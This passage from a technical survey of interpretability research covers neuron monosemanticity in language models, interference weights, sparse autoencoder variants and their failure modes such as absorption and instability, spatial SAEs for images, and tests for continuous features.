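The weakness of this idea is that almost any two things are connected somehow, so a person who looks for a connection will often find one. Related jobs also don't rule out superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition with uncorrelated features, which real data rarely have. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) built a small network in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* with two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. The connections between the groups varied more than the connections within them, and some were strongly negative. So superposition can also produce an orderly arrangement if the data are orderly.

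### What counts as one job

Cammarata's evidence on language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

These figures depend on the cutoff below which outputs are ignored. One pole responds most strongly to Donald Trump, but a lower cutoff also brings in MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds most strongly to the Titanic, and its weaker outputs include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Each pole could be counted as representing several concepts, or one concept and things related to it. The figures also depend on how finely concepts are divided, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one concept or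 two.

The tools also introduce errors. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations that had seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat". The tool did not detect this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Considering only strong outputs in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97 per cent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. That is an easier standard than having a single function, since a neuron with two related functions would pass. He warns against relying on any single score. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent can't measure how much cleaner language models have become, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed.

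### How many neurons a prediction needs

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports a measurement that needs no human judgement. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In every layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron outputs in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent.

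If the loss were 2 to begin with (an invented figure), a rise of 2.9 per cent would bring it to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct token a probability about 6 per cent lower than before. That is a small drop, considering that more than nine-tenths of the outputs were removed.

However, each layer also has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues kept all of its neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons when the shared experts' neurons are included. Ranking all the neurons together instead lowers this to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

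The reply also extends the test to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed, smallest model | Neurons needed, largest model | Rise |
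|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 | 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 | 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 | 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 | 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone reading a model neuron by neuron, the number of neurons matters more than the share, because nobody can read 286,000 neurons for one token. Answering a question about a particular output should require reading fewer, and Arora and colleagues built a method for tracing the neurons that affect a given output.

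The router may account for some of the cleanness. Neurons in an expert look unusually selective on the tokens the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests much of the selectivity comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The result may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

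### Sorting a neuron's responses into modes

A few strong outputs could still have many unrelated causes. To check for this, Tigges and colleagues take each of a neuron's responses and trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected. This small network of causes and effects is a *subcircuit*. They then cluster responses with similar subcircuits into groups, which they call *modes*. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

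Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest usually had a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but report that short descriptions still predict neuron firing fairly well.

This method changes what "polysemantic" means. The 2023 ratings were based on whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common. Here, two very different texts belong to the same mode if the same earlier neurons drive the response and the same later neurons use it. That is a sensible definition for anyone trying to understand a computation, and it could reveal a shared purpose that isn't apparent from the texts. But the same neuron could count as polysemantic under the old definition and not under the new one. Clustering also requires choosing how similar two subcircuits must be, so the problem of thresholds remains.

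### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, look mainly at a neuron's output rather than the texts that activate it. Since each neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, they ask what that vector contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John".

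By this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. They could still respond to unrelated inputs far more often. The neuron that responds to both a password cracker and a Gospel, for example, counts as clean only because the same word fits both, even though the topics are unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap also tested the other two objections to neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They also confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still tell how the model recalls it.

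Neurons seem better at changing a model's behaviour than at recognising what a text is about. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. Adding these neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect this if neurons are cleaner in what they add than in what activates them, but labelled examples would give a classifier an advantage anyway.

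### Interference weights

Even if every neuron had one clear function, the connections between neurons could still be confusing. When three features are arranged as a triangle in a plane, each should affect only its own readout, but it also has a connection of −0.5 to each of the other two. These *interference weights* exist only because the features share a space with too few dimensions. In the toy models of Olah and colleagues, two networks trained from different random starting points had matching useful connections but unrelated interference weights.

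*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) reports such a weight in a trained language model. The model has one layer and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Every input token has a direct connection to every possible output token, which makes 16.8 million connections. All of them pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so they are determined by about 2.1 million weights, and training can't set each connection separately.

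The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Yet the strongest direct connection from its last token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model push "utions" down. To measure how much a connection really affects the output, Turner and colleagues define its *effectiveness* as

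½ E[Var_p(a)]

where a lists how much the connection adds to each output token's score, p is the model's probability for each token, and E is the average over the data. If a connection affects just one token, this comes to ½a²p(1 − p) each time. A connection that adds 3 to the score of a token with a one-in-a-million probability has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. One that adds only 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.1. The connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best connections from "IN".

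Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all connections raised the loss, which was about 3.3 at the end of training, by only 0.01. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million connections for a model with one layer, because writing out every connection separately turns 2.9 million weights into 331 million. Roughly half of a random sample of connections improved predictions on average, so a better way of ranking them probably wouldn't shorten the list much.

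This study doesn't test Cammarata's claim about neurons, because Turner and colleagues assume that neurons are polysemantic and replace them with learned features before they begin. But the "utions" example is strong evidence of superposition in the residual stream, and it doesn't depend on the quality of those features because it involves only tokens.

The two findings can both be right. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model near its full capacity, but not in its neurons. The residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. In Turner and colleagues' model, its 256 numbers carry information about 4,096 tokens and the output of 1,024 neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't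 be worthwhile. She also cites a result from Goodfire, whose method for splitting a network's weights into components yielded fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, researchers can read individual neurons but can't work out how they interact just by looking at the weights between them.

### Unusual inputs and weak outputs

How simple a neuron looks also depends on the text used to test it. In a sample with no storms, the Colorado neuron would appear to have one mode. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply on LessWrong, argues that this matters because a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. It proposes tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.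 It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

The same concern applies to interference weights. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmless as long as other parts of the model outweigh it, but an unusual input might weaken their effect. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. They still think it likely that safety researchers can mostly ignore these weights, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

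Weak neuron outputs raise a related problem, because they may contain graded information. Suppose the Titanic neuron's output is 9 for the Titanic, 3 for another ocean liner, 1 for a steam engine and 0 for a bicycle (invented figures). A cutoff at 5 would make the neuron a Titanic detector, but it would discard the ranking of the other three by how closely they resemble the Titanic. Without cutoffs, many such neurons together could specify quite precisely what an unfamiliar ship is like. Curve neurons in image networks carry information about tilt in a similar way.

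The 2.9 per cent rise in loss suggests that language models make little use of weak outputs on average, but that average covers every token, and the next word rarely depends on an exact shade or angle. Tigges and colleagues also found that their descriptions were less precise for weaker outputs, so the outputs most likely to carry fine detail are also the hardest to describe. A more direct test would be to remove the weak outputs and measure how accurately a probe can still recover a shade or an angle.

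## Fitting a sparse dictionary

When features don't line up with neurons, an SAE can find, without labels, other directions to study. But it is hard to know which of these directions would reappear if someone repeated the procedure.

### From activations to atoms

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a fairly standard procedure on Pythia-70m, a small language model:

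1. Collect activations. They ran up to a billion tokens of text through the model and recorded the 512 numbers it produced for each token after a middle layer.
2. Choose a width and a sparsity. The width is the number of atoms, here 8,192, or 16 times the length of an activation. The sparsity is the number of atoms active at once, for which they tried 64, 128 and 256.
3. Train. The SAE starts from random weights and rebuilds a batch of 32,768 activations. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then moves on to the next batch.
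4. Revive or discard atoms that have stopped responding to anything.
5. Check the SAE on activations that it didn't see in training.

The SAE itself has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each row of W measures how far x extends along one direction, and g sets most of the results to zero. The columns of D are the atoms, and b and c are constant offsets. In the original version, g is a ReLU and training minimises

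‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the total strength multiplied by λ. Researchers also fix the length of every atom at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the strengths and doubling the length of all the atoms.

Finding the best sparse description of an activation normally takes a separate search. The encoder replaces that search with one multiplication and a cutoff, so it can miss a description that a slower method would find, as in the example of the three arrows in a plane.

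Atoms that never respond are called dead. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) count an atom as dead after more than 20 batches without a response. They add a term to the loss that trains dead atoms to reconstruct what the active ones missed. This doesn't always work. Lim and colleagues used the same kind of remedy, but when 256 atoms were active per token, only 21 per cent of their atoms responded at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens.

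To check reconstruction, researchers calculate R², the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE explains. They also replace x with x̂ inside the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Both tests are fairly easy to pass. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on 25 million tokens preserved a model's predictions about as well as SAEs trained on 500 million.

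### How the variants choose atoms

Most SAE variants differ in g, the step that decides which atoms stay active. Suppose the encoder's sums for five atoms are 3, 2, 0.5, 0.2 and −1. A ReLU keeps the four positive sums. TopK with k = 2 keeps the 3 and the 2. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each atom, so if every threshold is 0.4, it keeps the first three sums unchanged. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. For 1,000 activations and k = 2, it keeps the 2,000 largest sums, so one activation can use five atoms and another only one.

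The L1 penalty, unlike the others, makes strengths too small. If an atom exactly matches an activation of length 1, its strength z should be 1, but training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength is 0.9.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each choice of g also assumes something about how a network arranges its concepts. The paper covers L1, JumpReLU and TopK, but not the variants in the last two rows below, whose assumptions follow from how they work.

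| Variant | Which atoms stay active | Data that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (ReLU) | All with a positive sum, at a price for total strength | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | The same |
| TopK | The k largest for each input | Concepts differ in direction, and all need about the same number of atoms |
| BatchTopK | The largest in a batch, k per input on average | Some inputs need more atoms than others |
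| Matryoshka | Any of these rules, but the early atoms must also work alone | Concepts run from general to specific |

Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In one test, the clusters lay in a plane, and no straight line could separate some of them from the others. They scored atoms by F1, which is 1 when an atom responds to every member of a cluster and to nothing else. With L1 and JumpReLU, the best atoms scored 1 for a separable cluster but at most 0.5 for an inseparable one. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while L1 and JumpReLU used more atoms for clusters that needed them.

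They also built an SAE that measures distances to stored points instead of taking weighted sums, and it reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. They don't present it as the best design for every purpose, and the concepts in their experiments were mutually exclusive, which real ones often aren't. But the experiments show that a concept's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that it is absent from the network.

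### Why one atom can be cheaper than two

A sparsity penalty meant to reveal the separate features in an activation can also reward merging them, as Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. For example, let "red" be the direction (1, 0) and "triangle" the direction (0, 1), so a red triangle is (1, 1).

| Dictionary | Strengths for a red triangle | Active atoms | L1 cost |
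|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "triangle" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "Red triangle", at (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but using the combined atom gives a smaller L1 penalty, and under TopK it counts as one active atom instead of two.

Giving each combination its own atom requires a wider dictionary. Five colours and three shapes need eight separate atoms but 15 combined ones, so only a dictionary with atoms to spare has room for the combinations. How often the features occur apart also matters. A dictionary that contains only "red" and "red triangle" can't rebuild a triangle of no particular colour, because that would take a negative amount of red. We should therefore expect combined atoms mainly for features that usually occur together.

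*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment with two colours and two shapes in which SAEs mostly learned colour-shape pairs. In the first dataset, however, every input had one colour and one shape at equal strength. A commenter pointed out that this made the pairs the natural features of the data, so learning them was correct, and the author agreed. An SAE is trained only on activations, so it can't recover a distinction that is absent from them.

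### Splitting and absorption

*Splitting* happens when a wider dictionary replaces a general atom with narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "math". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, detect it with classifiers that can use only a few atoms. If a second atom makes the classifier much more accurate, the concept is probably divided between the two. In one SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, they found separate atoms for words beginning with "l" and "L". Such splitting does little harm, because both atoms are easy to find and a researcher can use them together.

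*Absorption* is harder to notice. A general atom remains and looks reliable, but it does not activate in certain cases that a more specific atom covers. Another of the Gemma SAEs has an atom for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It activates on most such words but not on "short", which has its own atom.

Chanin and colleagues showed that the "short" atom carried the missing information. They trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" atom overlapped with this direction only about a fifth as much as the general atom, but it was about five times as strong on the word "short", so it contributed about the same amount. Setting the "short" atom to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Doing so had hardly any effect when they first removed the atom's component along the probe's direction.

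The arithmetic is the same as for the red triangle. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 for using both and 1.41 for using a merged atom. A merged "red triangle" atom is wrong for a blue triangle, but the word "short" always starts with S, so its merged atom is never wrong and nothing discourages it. In a toy model with four features, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption affected that pair but not the other two features.

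Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption doesn't show up in an atom's strongest examples, because those are all correct. Finding the cases an atom misses requires labelled examples where it should activate. These misses matter a good deal if the atom is meant to detect something like deception.

Matryoshka SAEs address the problem by changing the loss. They add up the reconstruction errors for nested parts of the dictionary:

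Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m atoms and m takes several values, up to the full width. If "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 atoms and "short" comes later, silence on the word "short" leaves an error in the 1,000-atom reconstruction that no later atom can repair. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this prevented absorption in a toy model where a standard SAE showed it. On SAEBench, a common set of tests for SAEs, the design also substantially reduces absorption, splitting and combined atoms in Gemma-2-2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that it takes more computation and doesn't guarantee that a second training run will find the same atoms.

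### Different runs, different atoms

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the atoms of two runs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. An atom counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and the two atoms had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) in both their encoder and decoder directions.

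Runs shared 42 per cent of their atoms when the dictionaries had 32,768 atoms and were trained on the language model Pythia 160M, but only 30 per cent with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's atoms appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so any single run missed meaningful atoms that other runs found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

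These shares depend on how strict the matching is. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity of each atom to its best match, the share of atoms with a match above 0.7, and the stricter share that Paulo and Belrose use. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Lim and colleagues, compare only decoder directions, so their higher figures aren't directly comparable with the 30 per cent.

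Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, which let them estimate how often each atom comes back. They call an atom stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. They also compared SAE variants:

| Variant | Active atoms per token | R² | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
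| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The L1 version gives the most repeatable dictionary but explains the least variance. Within TopK, allowing more active atoms improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less repeatable. Lim and colleagues found a much steeper drop in repeatability on Pythia-70m. The share of atoms that recurred in all three runs was 64 per cent with 64 active atoms, 56 per cent with 128, and 3 per cent with 256. Dead atoms explain only part of the drop, since only 16 per cent of live atoms recurred at the highest setting.

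The unstable atoms seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones respond, but this still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing the stable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time for unstable atoms and 11 per cent for stable ones.

But the unstable atoms aren't just noise, because as a group they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions change. Different sets of directions can cover the same space, and no one set is the right one. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, while atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter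 of the time.

Curved ranges of activations, such as those for colours, may cause the same problem. Bhalla and colleagues note that a group of atoms can capture such a range if their combinations contain it, and many different groups could do that. This is a reason to treat small blocks of atoms as the unit, or to check whether single atoms each cover only part of a range.

More training makes atoms more stable, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of atoms strictly matched it. After 50 million, 29 per cent did. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable atoms fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens.

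Retraining an SAE several times takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. Using six simple statistics, they ranked a stable atom above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent using only how often the atom responds. The best single predictor was how closely an atom's direction matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Atoms in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They checked that this wasn't only because atoms in crowded regions are more likely to have some match nearby. The matched atoms responded to the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches didn't.

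### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give a much more optimistic account of SAEs. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and call its features *atomic*. A real SAE is probably too small to hold all of these features, and it is trained on only a sample of text. Their *recovery principle* is that it will still learn the most common atomic features, rather than mixtures of them, as long as its sparsity is about right.

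Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every feature after the m most common. A well-trained dictionary of m atoms is guaranteed to recover feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The guarantee is weak. Suppose the shares fall in proportion to 1/i², so that the tenth feature is a hundredth as common as the first. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for i up to about √(m/C). Even if C were 1, a dictionary of 10,000 atoms would be sure to recover only the 100 most common features. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover a much larger share in simulations, so the principle is more useful as a source of predictions than as a guarantee.

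They tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, each of which turns a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 atoms, on 90 million texts. They counted decoder directions as matching when their similarity reached 0.7.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in small dictionaries persist in all larger ones | 4,096 atoms against five larger sizes | 72.6% persisted for Gemini, 69.4% for Nemotron |
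| Dictionaries fitted to different texts share atoms | 16,384 atoms, five collections of text | Pairs shared 26 to 59% |
| Large dictionaries hold both general and specific atoms | Word prefixes, places and biological species | Average recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 atoms, at every level |

Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, usually shared about 1 per cent of its directions between collections, and at most 15 per cent. The similarity of the texts therefore doesn't fully explain the overlap between dictionaries.

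The third and most surprising prediction is that splitting should reverse. In the Gemini SAEs, one atom in a 512-atom dictionary responded to at least 88 per cent of the words tested with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, the closest match to a general "a" atom still responded to the "ah" words but missed most of the words with the other three prefixes. With 131,072 atoms, a general atom reappeared and responded to at least 93 per cent of each group, alongside separate atoms for the four prefixes.

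Peng and colleagues attribute the dip to "molecules", their term for atoms that mix several atomic features. If a dictionary has room for only one atom about pets, the best choice is mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat". If it has room for two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no atom responds to pets in general. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have their own atom only if there is room for three. In this account, splitting, absorption and combined atoms all come from a dictionary that is too small or too sparse. The dip disappeared when smaller dictionaries could have as many active atoms as the largest ones, so sparsity may be the main cause.

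This is harder to reconcile with Chanin and colleagues' conclusion that changing an SAE's size or sparsity wasn't enough to fix absorption. The loss function probably explains some of the difference. The L1 penalty is lower for a merged atom however wide the dictionary is, but with TopK, merging has no advantage once k is large enough to represent everything in the input. A wider dictionary should therefore help more with TopK than with L1.

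### How far the two findings conflict

Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent and Peng and colleagues' 70 per cent measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Peng and colleagues varied the size and the data, not just the random seed, and didn't use the encoder in their matching. Their activations also summarise whole texts, whereas Paulo and Belrose studied what one layer computes for each token.

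The 70 per cent also refers to a fairly small dictionary, which should contain mainly common features. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, too, the atoms that responded most often tended to be the ones that all nine runs found. A smaller percentage can also be a larger number of atoms, since 42 per cent of 32,768 is about 13,800 and 30 per cent of 131,072 is about 39,300. Those dictionaries come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with larger dictionaries finding more of the common features along with a longer tail of unreliable atoms.

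The remaining disagreement is about the tail. Paulo and Belrose say that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, while Peng and colleagues expect larger ones to keep finding more atomic features. The answer could differ from feature to feature. The atomic theory assumes that no small set of atomic directions is redundant, but any three directions in a plane are. For features like the 20 that Gerasimov and colleagues compressed into a plane, no dictionary size would make the individual directions unique. Retraining the 131,072-atom embedding SAEs from several seeds would show how many such features there are.

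For now, I would say, common atoms that recur across seeds and sizes have a fair claim to reflect something in the activations.

Sensible top examples are not enough to show that a rare atom from a single run is reliable. Even if an atom reappears across runs, the network may never use it.

### Neighbouring patches in images

An SAE for images usually treats each patch as a separate example, although a lawn or a ceiling covers many adjacent patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches of an image leaves the usual loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not favour an atom that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it. The paper also reports atoms whose activation maps have holes in the middle of an object, and neighbouring patches of one surface that activate different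 atoms.

Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, describes each patch i with two sets of strengths. The smooth part, sᵢ, is for content that the patch shares with its neighbours, and the local part, rᵢ, is for edges and small objects. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, without looking at the patch itself, and then uses the local part to explain what is left over. The loss has the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms, plus

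(μ/2) [Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²]

The sums with two indices run over pairs of neighbouring patches, wᵢⱼ is the weight of each pair, and μ sets how much the layout matters. The first sum penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part. The last sum rewards differences in the local part, and the middle sum stops that reward from growing without limit.

Suppose a "grass" atom has strengths 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 across a row of five patches. With all weights at 1, the first sum is 2, because the zero differs from the patches on both sides. If the zero is instead at the end of the row, where the lawn stops, the sum is 1. An ordinary SAE loss is the same in both cases.

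Mencattini and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with known concepts, using 300 settings for each of four SAE variants. Spatial-SAE matched the true concepts better in every setting with TopK and BatchTopK, in 98.7 per cent of settings with JumpReLU and in 85.7 per cent with ReLU. Its reconstruction was better in every setting with JumpReLU and worse in every setting with the other three variants.

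They then used activations from DINOv2, an image network from Meta, for photographs in which people had labelled every region. For each labelled class, they found the atom that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a trained linear probe. With TopK, the average ratio rose from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent. They also scored whether patches in the same region had more similar descriptions than equally distant patches in different regions, and this score rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both scores also improved for the other three variants.

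Reconstruction was again worse, mostly in fine detail. The ordinary SAE's R² was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues consider this a good trade because concepts mostly occupy broad regions. That is true of grass and ceilings, the kind of thing the labels cover, but less clearly true of thin stripes, the edge of a shadow or the tilt of a small curve. A researcher who cares about those may prefer the ordinary SAE's fragmented dictionary.

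## Testing whether a feature is discrete or continuous

Suppose an SAE has one atom for curves tilted by about 20 degrees and another for curves tilted by about 35. The network might sort tilts into a few fixed categories, or it might represent every tilt in between, with the SAE dividing the range into pieces. The dictionary could look much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers change one quantity, such as tilt, in small steps and track how the activations change.

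### The basic test

Bhalla and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

1. Write a sentence with a gap and fill it with many values, as in "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They used 150 temperatures, 99 ages, 199 years and about 900 colours.
2. Record the activation for the last token, here at layer 19.
3. Find the principal components of these activations and plot the activations along the top two or three.
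4. Run the activations through an SAE and plot each atom's strength against the temperature, age or year. This plot is the atom's *tuning curve*, a term from neuroscience.

If the network represents temperature as a single direction, one atom should grow steadily stronger as the temperature rises. If the activations follow a curve, several atoms should each respond to part of the temperature range, and neighbouring parts should overlap. If the network distinguishes only a few values, such as "cold" and "hot", the activations should form clumps.

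Temperatures and ages lay along lines, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. The tuning curves were less regular. Most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit of a year, and so once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. The year 1987 therefore shares some atoms with 1977 and others with 1988.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports orderly tuning curves for bracket nesting depth but erratic ones for the size of a number. In Gemma-2-2B, one atom responded only at nesting depth 0, another's response rose steadily with depth, and others peaked at particular depths. For number size, the principal components also showed no clear order.

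### When two dimensions make one feature

A two-dimensional plot may show one feature that needs both dimensions or two separate one-dimensional features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent (as latitude and longitude might be) or never active together (like separate directions for breeds of dog).

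Days of the week, equally spaced around a circle, show how the definition works:

| Day | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A horizontal position of −0.22 leaves only Wednesday and Saturday, so the vertical position must be 0.97 or −0.97. The two positions are far from independent. If all days are equally common, the positions share at least 1.95 bits of information however we rotate the axes, and identifying a day takes only 2.81 bits. Engels and colleagues call this minimum the *separability index*:

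S(f) = min I(a; b)

where a and b are the two parts of the feature f, I is the information they share, and the minimum is over all rotations. A high value means that the feature doesn't split into independent parts.

To test for parts that are never active together, they find the line that passes close to the most points. The *mixture index* is the share of inputs near that line. If seven breeds of dog each had their own axis, six of the seven would be at zero on any one axis, which gives an index of 86 per cent. A line can pass through at most two of the seven days of the week, which gives 29 per cent, so weekdays pass both tests.

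A circular arrangement doesn't always show that a feature is continuous. For example, four seasons spaced equally around a circle form a square, and the corners of a square correspond to the four combinations of two independent yes-or-no features.

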